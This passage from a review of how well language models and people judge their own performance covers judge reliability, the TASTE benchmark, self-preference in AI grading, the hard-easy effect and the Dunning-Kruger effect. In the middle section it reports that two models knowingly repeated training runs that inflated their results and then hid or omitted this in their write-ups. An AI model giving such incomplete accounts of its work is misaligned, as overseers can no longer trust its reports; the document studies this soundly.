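$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If a single judge's ratings have a reliability of .50, averaging the ratings of four judges raises it to .80, and averaging nine raises it to .90. In the example above, the observed correlation would rise from .42 with one judge to .54 with four and .57 with nine.

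### When the disagreement isn't noise

All of this assumes that the work has a true quality, which every judge sees imperfectly. That assumption is doubtful for research proposals. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 proposals, with four researchers rating each. When two researchers independently rated the same two proposals and each preferred one, they agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

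The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and Baig and colleagues sorted the reasons. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. More judges would help with problems like these. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. If two researchers value novelty differently, there may be no true score for an average to approach. A model's forecast could then match one reviewer's score but not the other's, and it would make little sense to call its self-assessment good or bad.

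Judges can also agree because they share a bias. If they all reward fluent writing, their reliability will be high even when the essays are shallow. If the model also rates its own work by fluency, its self-ratings will correlate more strongly with the judges' scores than with quality. This is a particular risk when the judge is another AI, since some studies that Karjus and colleagues review found that AI graders reward surface fluency over deeper reasoning.

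Verifiable tasks also have this problem, because answer keys can be wrong. If the official answer to a hard calculation has an error, a model that gets it right will be marked wrong.

When a model is very accurate, a few errors in the answer key can ruin a measure of its self-knowledge. Suppose a model got 49 of 50 calculations right and gave its lowest confidence to the one it got wrong. Its true AUROC would be 1. But if errors in the key caused four of the correct answers to be marked wrong, and the model was no less confident in those four than in the other correct answers, the observed AUROC would be about .6. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the key.

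### Predicting what experts will prefer

To test whether models can predict experts' preferences, Baig and colleagues first had to find preferences that other experts tended to share. Even after discussion, overall agreement was only 49%. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals that a confident rater had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and they limited how often any proposal appeared. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which the other researchers' scores matched the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time.

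The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, narrowly above chance. No other model did reliably better than guessing.

The models had to say which of two proposals a researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the proposals, with the help of a long series of prompts. It was also one of the models tested, so it was choosing between pieces of its own work, and it did no better than chance. But none of the models was predicting its own success. The others were judging Opus 4.6's work, and nobody asked Opus 4.6 how its proposals would fare before it wrote them.

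The result still bears on self-prediction, because a model that can't predict which of two plans experts will prefer seems unlikely to predict how they will receive its own. Noisy judges can't fully explain the gap between 60% and 77%, since the held-out researchers were compared with the same answers. Baig and colleagues found more specific causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

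Results on this benchmark call for caution because, with 92 pairs, guessing can easily produce anything from 40% to 60%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the benchmark partly tests models on one person's taste. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 had little reasoning and no web search. The researchers' timetable matches that estimate, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. Fable 5 did score higher with more reasoning, going from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest.

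Research judgment may also consist of several skills. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found, in a test based on political science, that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. A model could be good at predicting how its methods will be received and bad at predicting how its ideas will be received.

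### Preferring one's own work

A model that overrates its own work may also prefer it to better work by a person or another model. But a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right, so a preference counts as bias only if it is stronger than the difference in quality justifies.

*When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased. More capable models also tend to produce better work, so such a comparison needs an independent measure of quality.

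Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared research plans by human experts and AI models in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. For each of eight research projects, a human expert and three AI models each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four physicists and two newer models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. The table gives the physicists' average score for each kind of author, and how far each AI reviewer's average was above or below it.

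| Author of the plan | Physicists' score | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | +1.38 | +1.41 |
| Claude | 3.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | +0.79 | +0.67 |
| Human expert | 3.52 | +0.07 | −0.05 |

The AI reviewers agreed with the physicists about the human plans but scored the AI plans much higher than the physicists did. The gap was largest for clarity and structure, where the AI plans got close to full marks. But the AI reviewers didn't favour their own maker's models. Claude's scores exceeded the physicists' by more for ChatGPT's plans than for Claude's, and both AI reviewers gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans, which the physicists liked least. The AI reviewers seem to prefer the way AI models write, whichever family the model belongs to.

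The sample is small, and the physicists often disagreed with one another, so their average scores are only a rough guide to quality. The plans came from mid-2025 models and the reviews from 2026 models, so no model was strictly judging its own work. Still, the results suggest that if a model based its forecast on how it would rate such a plan, the forecast would be about a point higher than the physicists' score.

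Models can also overstate their results without being overconfident in them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training language models. Neither model's method came close to the human-made one used for comparison. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck, and both noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

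GPT-6 Astra failed in a different way in Hong and colleagues' October round. It ran an experiment on other models with an output limit so tight that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a key finding about the models, apparently without noticing its own mistake. Astra's error looks like poor self-assessment, whereas Fable 5 and Sol seem to have judged their work more accurately than their reports suggest. Asking a model separately how likely its work is to hold up is therefore better than relying on the tone of its report.

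The way researchers ask even that question can bias the answer. A model may rate an answer higher just because it appears as the model's own turn in a conversation. Researchers can address this by showing the model its own work and someone else's in the same format, without saying which is which. But removing the names may not hide the author. In the physics study, both main AI reviewers correctly classified all 32 plans as written by a human or an AI.

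### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether models predict their own success better in verifiable domains, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of task and collect a forecast before each attempt. They would also have to match the tasks for difficulty, because a lower success rate can by itself make a model look more overconfident. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

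Researchers can match a model's success rates on essays and coding problems by adjusting the pass mark for essays. If the model solves half of the coding problems, they can use one batch of essays to find a score that half of them reach. They can then ask the model to estimate its chance of reaching that score on new essays. The model would need to know the pass mark and see some marked examples, just as it knows that a program has to pass its tests.

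Judging would take the most work. If one judge has a reliability of .50, it takes nine to reach .90, so 200 essays from a single model would need 1,800 ratings. The judges should work independently and not know who wrote each essay. Researchers would estimate reliability in both domains, including the error rate of the answer keys, and compare the results before and after correcting for unreliability. If the gap disappeared after the correction, unreliable scoring would be the likely cause. If it remained, models would probably be worse at judging themselves on open-ended work, unless the judges shared a bias that the correction can't remove.

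None of these studies meets all the conditions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the same 12 models in eight domains, but they defined success as a correct answer and collected most of their ratings after the attempt. TASTE and the physics study had several human judges for each proposal, but neither asked the models that wrote the proposals to predict how people would rate them.

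## Overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found the hard-easy effect in people in 1977, using general-knowledge questions. As Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) recount in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. In the usual version of the task, each question has two possible answers, and people choose one and rate their confidence in it from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%.

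The pattern also appears when people forecast their own performance. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) asked 410 people in Paris and Montreal to solve anagrams at three levels of difficulty. Before starting, participants watched a one-minute demonstration and estimated their chance of passing each level. They were underconfident about the easy first level and overconfident about the harder ones.

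Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, used whole quizzes instead of single questions. They gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. After each quiz, the students estimated their score, and they were paid for accurate estimates. On easy quizzes, they scored 8.86 on average and estimated 8.64. On medium quizzes, they scored 5.92 and estimated 5.93. On hard quizzes, they scored 0.71 and estimated 1.50. The students knew which quizzes were hard, but their estimates varied less than their scores did.

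### Why the pattern is so easy to produce

Suppose average confidence $c$ depends on accuracy $x$ along a straight line:

$$c = a + bx$$

Subtracting accuracy gives overconfidence:

$$c - x = a - (1-b)\,x$$

If $b = 1$, confidence keeps pace with accuracy, and overconfidence is the same at every level of difficulty. If $b$ is below 1, every extra point of accuracy removes $1-b$ points of overconfidence. It reaches zero at

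$$x^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

Below this crossing point people are overconfident, and above it they are underconfident. If the crossing point falls outside the range from 0 to 100%, only one of the two errors appears. From the hard quizzes to the easy ones, the students' scores rose by 8.15 points and their estimates by 7.14, which gives a $b$ of about .88. A model that states 80% on every task has a $b$ of 0 and a crossing point of 80%.

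So the hard-easy effect needs no special bias about hard tasks. It appears whenever confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does, and that is nearly always. Merkle (2009), in *The Disutility of the Hard-Easy Effect in Choice Confidence*, gives the exact condition. Overconfidence falls with accuracy if and only if

$$r \cdot \text{sd}(c) < \text{sd}(x)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across tests, and sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A bored student who picks confidence ratings at random meets this condition, because $r$ is then 0. Under realistic assumptions, so does almost everyone else. Merkle concludes that the effect can't tell good judges from bad ones, or help psychologists choose between theories of confidence.

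### The dispute over what causes it in people

Many psychologists once saw the effect as evidence of flawed thinking, such as searching memory mainly for reasons why a chosen answer is right. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) explained the effect more simply, as a result of random error in judgements. When researchers group judgements by the true probability, the average rating is less extreme than the truth, so people look underconfident. Grouping the same judgements by the stated rating makes people look overconfident, because the "100% sure" group includes some judgements that error raised to 100%.

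The limits of the rating scale also contribute to this. Suppose someone knows their exact chance of being right on every two-choice question, but gives ratings that are 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half. On questions the person is sure to answer correctly, the rating can't go above 100%, so it averages 95%. On pure guesses, it can't go below 50%, so it averages 55%. At 75%, the errors cancel. This produces a hard-easy effect with a $b$ of .8 and a crossing at 75%, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found the crossing.

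Luck has a similar effect. Suppose someone has exactly a 75% chance of answering each question correctly on several 20-question tests, and always states 75% confidence. If they get 17 right (85%) on one test, they seem underconfident by 10 points. If they get 13 right (65%) on another, they seem overconfident by 10. Because accuracy is used both to measure a test's difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, bad luck makes the test look harder and the person look more overconfident, and good luck does the reverse.

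Juslin and colleagues tried to remove both effects from 17 sets of data collected in their own laboratory. Before any correction, overconfidence fell by .63 points for each extra point of accuracy. Correcting for the ends of the scale reduced this to .41. To correct for luck, they measured accuracy on half the questions and overconfidence on the other half, which reduced it to .42. With both corrections it was .20, not reliably different from zero. They warn that each correction rests on assumptions, and that mistakes may build up when corrections are combined. Nor did everyone accept that random error explains so much. *Psychological Review*, the journal that had published Erev and colleagues' paper, carried a critique of it in 2000 under the title *Should Observed Overconfidence Be Dismissed as a Statistical Artifact?*

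Moore and Healy treat the effect as real but largely reasonable. Before a quiz, a student expects some score $m$. Afterwards the student has a rough impression $y$ of how it went. Because the impression may be wrong, a sensible estimate falls between the two:

$$\text{estimate} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,y$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. If impressions are right on average, this is the straight line from before, with $a = \alpha m$ and $b = 1-\alpha$, and the crossing point is simply $m$. People overestimate their scores on quizzes that turn out harder than they expected and underestimate them on quizzes that turn out easier. (Moore and Healy don't believe that people do this calculation exactly, only that their estimates usually end up between expectation and evidence.)

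### Eleven models on six tests

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in 11 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They registered their plans in advance. On most of the tests, each model reasoned briefly, answered and then stated its confidence, so these ratings were made after answering. They report average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Weighting their published results by the number of questions gives about 81% and 72%, but the gap is 9 points either way.

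The average hides large differences between the tests. These figures are averages over the 11 models:

| Test | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science quiz (SciQ) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| Predicting lifespans (LifeEval) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
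| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

Models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the other four. They were most overconfident on the logic puzzles, even though their accuracy was lower on two other tests, so overconfidence did not always increase with difficulty.

HaluEval doesn't really belong on a scale of difficulty. The researchers gave the models ready-made answers, about half of them false, told the models that the answers were their own, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The 52.1% "accuracy" is the share of true answers in the test, so it would be the same even for a model that recognised every false answer.

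The two easy tests also leave little room for overconfidence. A model with 96% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 4 points, even if it reports 100% confidence every time. Any model that varies its ratings can be expected to show some underconfidence on these tests, but Claude Haiku 3 was underconfident by 21 points on reading comprehension, far more than expected.

### Varying difficulty while the task stays the same

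Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only difficulty. A typical question states that an American man has lived to at least 25, then asks the model at what age he will die and how likely its guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the minimum age or the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. It is easy to guess the age at death within 20 years, especially for someone who is already 80, but hard to guess it within one year for almost anyone.

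The researchers don't need to wait for anybody to die, because official US life tables give the chance of success directly. If the model guesses age $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, that chance is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from the minimum age to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the chance of success for the best possible guess. Even a perfect guesser would average only 56.8%.

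With a one-year margin, models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and their true chance of success was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. A straight line between these two points has a slope of

$$b = \frac{80.5 - 34.2}{92.0 - 9.6} \approx .56$$

and an intercept $a$ of about 28.8 points. Models start from nearly 29% and add just over half a point of confidence for every point of accuracy. The crossing is at 28.8 / (1 − .56), or about 66%. Two points always fit a line perfectly, but this one also does fairly well in between. At the average accuracy over all four margins, 53.4%, it predicts a confidence of 58.8%, and the actual average was 60.6%. In Moore and Healy's terms, the models behave as if they expected to succeed about two-thirds of the time and gave that expectation 44% of the weight.

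LifeEval also avoids some of the objections to the human research. The researchers calculate the chance of success instead of counting successes, so luck can't create the effect. Random error at the ends of the scale can't explain much of it either. Juslin and colleagues estimated that people's ratings contain random error with a standard deviation of about 14 points. If models' ratings had normally distributed errors of that size, setting the values below zero to zero would raise an average of 9.6% to about 12%, far below 34.2%.

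Models differed greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. Michael and colleagues calculated how much each model's overconfidence rose per point of difficulty, which is roughly $1-b$. The average was .168 for five models sold as reasoning models and .732 for six chat models. When the task became 10 points harder, the reasoning models therefore lowered their confidence by about 8 points and the chat models by about 3. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of .996, so its confidence stayed close to 80% whatever the margin. DeepSeek-R1 had a coefficient of .053, so it showed almost no hard-easy effect.

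This doesn't prove that reasoning helps, because the two groups also differ in age and size. Their coefficients overlap too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model, had a coefficient of .192, lower than the .327 of Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model.

Some models may also have memorised the life tables, which would let them recall the probability without assessing their own uncertainty. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the written reasoning for specific values from the tables, and it found strong evidence of them in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers kept only answers with no sign of table values, the average coefficients hardly changed (.197 and .728), but only 35 to 45 answers remained from each of three reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because it almost never quoted the tables. Its coefficient was .177 on the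 692 answers that remained.

A harder problem is that LifeEval's difficulty is unusual. The one-year questions are hard because nobody can predict a death that precisely, and the question states the margin. A programming task is usually hard because the model lacks some knowledge or skill, and it may not detect that gap. I expect models to adjust their confidence less well to that kind of difficulty, and the logic puzzle results suggest the same. Seven of the 11 models got only 29% to 45% of the puzzles right, but their average confidence was still 78%.

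### From school questions to expert questions

The students' slope of .88 and the models' slope of .56 come from very different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, made a closer comparison by giving models ten questions at a time, as Moore and Healy did with their students. They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

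The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model in the paper's appendix, is an extreme example. It answered sets of questions and then estimated what percentage it had got right. Its accuracy fell from 73.5% on high-school biology to 34.4% on expert physics, but its estimate fell only from 85.5% to 81.1%.

School levels were a poor guide to which questions are hard for models, so difficulty has to be measured by each model's own results. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, got 48.7% of the high-school physics questions right and 52.0% of the college ones when it gave a confidence with each answer.

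Xu and colleagues then tried asking for confidence without an answer. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could get right, and in a separate conversation it answers them. That makes the estimate an in-advance prediction. The table shows the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level, in percentage points:

| Model | Confidence given with each answer | Score estimated after answering ten | Score estimated without answering |
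| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The paper reports a 58% reduction for GPT-4o between the first and last columns, but that figure belongs to Claude 3 Sonnet, because the averages for the two models are swapped. The middle column separates the effects of two changes. Estimating a total instead of rating each answer helped GPT-4o, helped Llama a little and made Claude worse. Leaving out the answers helped all three.

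The improvement came mostly on hard questions. On expert physics, Claude's error fell from 55.6 to 16.7 points, but on high-school biology, where it got nearly 90% right, its error rose from 2.3 to 11.3. For Claude and Llama, leaving out the answers lowered confidence but left it fairly flat, which changes the straight line's $a$ more than its $b$. Lowering $a$ reduces overconfidence on hard questions and creates underconfidence on easy ones. Only GPT-4o's line became clearly steeper.

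GPT-4o even reversed the pattern when it estimated its score without answering, in a small test with 100 questions from each of two sets of factual questions without answer options. It expected 25% on the harder set and got 36%, and expected 75% on the easier set and got 74%. Its expected scores differed more between the sets than its actual scores did, and it was underconfident on the hard questions and about right on the easy ones. When it gave its confidence along with its answers, it was more confident on the harder set (87.0%, with 31% correct) than on the easier one (77.2%, with 74% correct). Xu and colleagues suspect that producing an answer moves a model's confidence towards a standard level, but they haven't tested this.

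The researchers also gave the models personas. All three models gave much higher estimates for an expert than for a layperson, while their accuracy stayed about the same in either role. The prompts suggest an explanation other than poor self-assessment. When measuring accuracy, the researchers told the model that it was an expert, but when measuring confidence, they described an expert called "A" and asked how many questions A could answer. The model was therefore estimating someone else's performance, and it was right to expect an expert to do better than a layperson.

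The demographic personas are a better test, because there the prompt asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude became underconfident in these roles. Their estimates were lower as women than as men, and lower as people aged 18–24 or over 55 than as people in between, again with little change in accuracy. GPT-4o's estimates barely differed. (On race, the paper is inconsistent, describing the Asian persona as more confident in one place and less confident in another.)

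A prompt can therefore raise or lower a model's confidence without changing what it can do, so the level of difficulty at which overconfidence turns into underconfidence is not fixed for a given model. With a slope like LifeEval's, a change of wording that adds 10 points to $a$ moves this crossing by 10 / (1 − .56), or about 23 points. A model that was underconfident on tasks with 80% accuracy could then become overconfident on them. Training on human ratings may shift confidence too.

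### How a difficulty gap can pass for a domain gap

In Michael and colleagues' results, models were overconfident by 25.5 points on logic puzzles and underconfident by 5.2 on the science quiz. It would be natural to conclude that models know themselves better in science than in logic. But four of the models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) got about 96% of the logic puzzles right, so for them both tests were easy. Separating them from the other seven gives a different picture:

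| Models | Accuracy, logic | Accuracy, science | Overconfidence, logic | Overconfidence, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 11 | 58.6% | 96.2% | +25.5 | −5.2 |
| The four strong at logic | 96.2% | 97.5% | −2.0 | −6.3 |
| The other seven | 37.0% | 95.5% | +41.2 | −4.6 |

The gap between logic and science is about 4 points for the four models that found both tests easy, and 46 points for the other seven. Both groups answered the same questions, so most of the apparent difference between the domains is a difference in difficulty. Only 86 logic puzzles remained after the researchers dropped every question that any model failed to answer in a usable form, but a 46-point gap is far too large to be sampling error.

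Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. Models were less accurate on the true-or-false trivia than on reading comprehension (82% against 94%) but more confident (92% against 82%). If confidence rises at all with accuracy, a 12-point difference in accuracy can produce at most a 12-point difference in overconfidence, but the difference here was 23 points. One possible factor is how the researchers asked for confidence. For trivia, models gave a single confidence level for their answer. For reading comprehension, they had to divide 100% among four options, which may have led them to give the alternatives more weight.

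The same problem arises in research on people. Juslin and colleagues compared questions that researchers had picked for their tests with questions drawn at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of large German cities. Picked questions tend to include more traps, where a clue that usually works gives the wrong answer. For example, colder winters usually suggest that a city is farther north, but New York is colder than Rome in winter and Rome is farther north. People's average confidence was 73% on both kinds of question. They got 64% of the picked questions right, so they were overconfident by 9 points, and 72% of the random ones, so they were overconfident by 1 point.

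Critics replied that the random questions were easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared only hard sets, matched so that accuracy was 65% for both kinds. Overconfidence was then 10 points on the picked questions and 5 on the random ones. Matching reduced the gap from 8 points to 5, so the choice of questions mattered as well as their difficulty. The same could happen with tests for AI. If the makers of a coding test keep the problems that models tend to fail, and the makers of a history test don't, models will look more overconfident about coding even where they succeed equally often on both tests.

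To compare two domains fairly, researchers would have to match the tasks on difficulty separately for each model, since a logic puzzle that is easy for Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard for GPT-4o. They would need one set of attempts to choose the tasks and another to measure overconfidence. Otherwise, the tasks they classed as hard would include some on which the model was just unlucky, and luck would produce a hard-easy effect, as it does in people. The tasks would also need the same format, including the number of answer options and the wording of the confidence question.

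If confidence rises linearly with success rate, researchers only need to match the average success rates. AUROC rises when easy and hard tasks are mixed, so to compare it they would have to match the full distribution of task difficulty.

Exact matches may be hard to find, so researchers can also test each domain at several levels of difficulty and fit a line to each domain's results. If the lines for coding and history coincide, the domains differ only in how hard their tasks are. If the coding line is higher at the same success rate, the model is more overconfident about coding than about history.

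## Whether weaker models overrate themselves more

The hard-easy effect appears across tests of different difficulty, while the Dunning-Kruger effect appears across people of different skill taking the same test. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports four studies of Cornell undergraduates. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were and were scored on how well their ratings agreed with those of professional comedians. The other three studies used tests with answer keys, and after each test students estimated how many questions they had got right and what percentage of their classmates they had beaten (their percentile).

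| Test | Lowest-scoring quarter: percentile, actual and estimated | Highest-scoring quarter: percentile, actual and estimated | Lowest-scoring quarter: right answers, actual and estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic, 20 law-school questions | 12, 62 | 86, 68 | 9.6, 14.2 |
| Grammar, 20 questions | 10, 61 | 89, 70 | 9.2, 12.9 |
| Logic, 10 card problems | 13, 53 | 90, 79 | 0.3, 5.5 |

Over all four studies, the lowest quarter was at the 12th percentile and put itself at the 62nd. The highest quarter underestimated its rank.

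Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that performing well and judging performance take the same skill. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar makes mistakes and, for the same reason, can't see them. To test this, they asked students to mark other people's grammar tests. The marks given by the highest-scoring quarter of students correlated .66 with the true scores, compared with .37 for the lowest-scoring quarter.

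They also tried teaching the missing skill. The card problems show four cards and a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an odd number on the other", and ask which cards one must turn over to check the rule. After the test, half the students had a short lesson on solving such problems. All the students then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the lowest-scoring quarter, students who had the lesson judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, against 3.5 for those who didn't. The lesson also cut their average estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while those in the same quarter who had no lesson raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

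This is good evidence that people who don't know the method can't mark their own answers. But the lesson covered the problems the students had just attempted, so it worked much like an answer key. The 3.5 is also oddly below the 5 that tossing a coin would give, so the students weren't simply unsure. They seem to have applied a wrong rule and trusted it, which may not be how people usually fail a test.

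### The statistical reply

The best-known objection is that the pattern would appear even if everybody had the same insight into their own ability. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, trace this objection to a 2002 paper by Krueger and Mueller (Krueger is not the Kruger of Dunning–Kruger). The objection requires only that people's estimates correlate imperfectly with their performance and that most people think they are better than average.

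Write $a$ for someone's actual percentile and $e$ for the estimate. If the two correlate at $r$ and the relation is a straight line, the average estimate at each actual percentile is

$$E[e \mid a] = \bar{e} + r\,\frac{s_e}{s_a}\,(a - 50)$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average estimate over everyone, and $s_e$ and $s_a$ are the standard deviations of the estimates and the actual percentiles. Take a correlation of .3 and equal standard deviations. The lowest quarter has an average percentile of 12.5, which is 37.5 below the middle, so its average estimate is only .3 × 37.5, or about 11 points, below everyone's average. Kruger and Dunning's students put their sense of humour and their logical ability at the 66th percentile on average. The table shows what happens with that average and with an unbiased one.

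| Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimate if the average is 50 | Error | Estimate if the average is 66 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 12.5 | 39 | +26 | 55 | +42 |
| Second | 37.5 | 46 | +9 | 62 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 54 | −9 | 70 | +7 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 61 | −26 | 77 | −10 |

The last two columns closely resemble the real data. On the humour test, students in the lowest quarter were at the 12th percentile but estimated that they were at the 58th. However, the calculation does not make weak students worse judges of themselves than strong ones.

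Kruger and Dunning had anticipated this objection and replied that a purely statistical effect should produce equal errors in the lowest and highest quarters, whereas their lowest quarter was nearly four times as far off as their highest. But this only rules out a statistical effect without the better-than-average bias. With the bias, the errors in the table are 42 and 10 points, also a ratio of about four.

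If weak performers really are worse judges, their estimates should also be more scattered than those of strong performers around the line relating estimates to actual performance, or the line should bend at the low end. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for both patterns in a sample from the general public and, according to Magnus and Peresetsky, found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had.

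Magnus and Peresetsky argue that weaker students overrate themselves more because the grade scale has a floor and a ceiling, which also contribute to the hard-easy effect. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their statistics grade halfway through the exam, with a bonus point for coming within 3 points. Their statistical model treats each prediction as the true grade plus random error, adjusted to stay between 0 and 100. They report a near-perfect fit and call the weaker students' greater overestimation an artefact.

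However, the closest-fitting curve assumes random errors with a standard deviation of 29.6 points, while the students' actual errors had a standard deviation of 13.0. A second way of fitting the model gives a realistic 12.7, but with errors that small, the limits of the scale hardly affect most students' predictions. For example, a student who scored 20 would predict about 21 on average. The limits of the scale are therefore a weaker explanation than the imperfect correlation.

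### What remains of the effect in people

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, found that the statistical explanation doesn't fully account for the Dunning-Kruger effect. They modelled a sensible test-taker who combines a prior belief about their own ability with a sense of whether each answer was right. The model can produce the effect in two ways: the prior belief can pull everyone's estimate towards the same value, or weak performers can be worse at sensing whether they are right. The researchers tested both explanations by repeating two of the original studies, one on grammar and one on logic, with about 4,000 people each. Both results favoured the second explanation.

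In Moore and Healy's formula for the hard-easy effect, people with a less reliable impression of how they did rely more on what they expected beforehand. If that expectation is optimistic and weak performers have the least reliable impressions, weak performers will stay closest to it.

But weak performers should find it harder to tell their right answers from their wrong ones even if they have perfect insight. Suppose two people each choose between two options using noisy evidence and report exactly how strong that evidence is. If the first person's evidence is good enough to get 84% of answers right (a d′ of 2), the AUROC of their reports is about .80. If the second person's is only good enough to get 69% right (a d′ of 1), the AUROC is about .66, even though both report their evidence equally accurately. A fair test of Kruger and Dunning's explanation therefore has to separate the quality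 of people's evidence from how well they use it, as the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is meant to do.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, ran such a test with 151 students and graduates. To measure skill, they had each person solve 48 puzzles by choosing which of two options completed a pattern of shapes. Each person then did 90 more, rating their confidence after each one and estimating their overall performance at the end. Because separate sets of puzzles measured skill and overestimation, lucky and unlucky guesses couldn't make weaker people appear to overrate themselves more.

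Less skilled people still overestimated their rank more, with a correlation of −.57 between skill and overestimation. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (meta-d′ correlated .66 with d′). But the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was unrelated to skill (−.13, with an interval that includes zero), so weak performers used their poorer evidence as well as strong performers used theirs. Weak performers were also less confident than strong performers.

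The researchers then estimated how much of the link between skill and overestimation each factor explained. Test performance explained more than all of it (−.69, against a total of −.54), while the measures of self-insight worked slightly in the other direction (+.15). So people with low scores overestimated their rank because their scores were low and their estimates were vague, not because they lacked insight.

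Both studies found that weak performers are worse at telling when they are right. They disagree about whether this causes the overestimation, and they used different tasks. McIntosh and colleagues allow for an exception when someone follows a mistaken rule and so gives wrong answers with high confidence. The card problems look like a case of this, which may be why the original explanation seemed to fit them so well. The pattern may also be weaker outside tests with right answers. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* looked for it in people's ratings of their own creativity, both absolute and relative to others, and did not find strong evidence of it.

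### Three claims about models

Researchers who report a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models may mean any of these claims:

- Weak models overestimate themselves more than strong models do.
- A model overestimates itself more in the domains where it is weak.
- Weak models are worse than strong models at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

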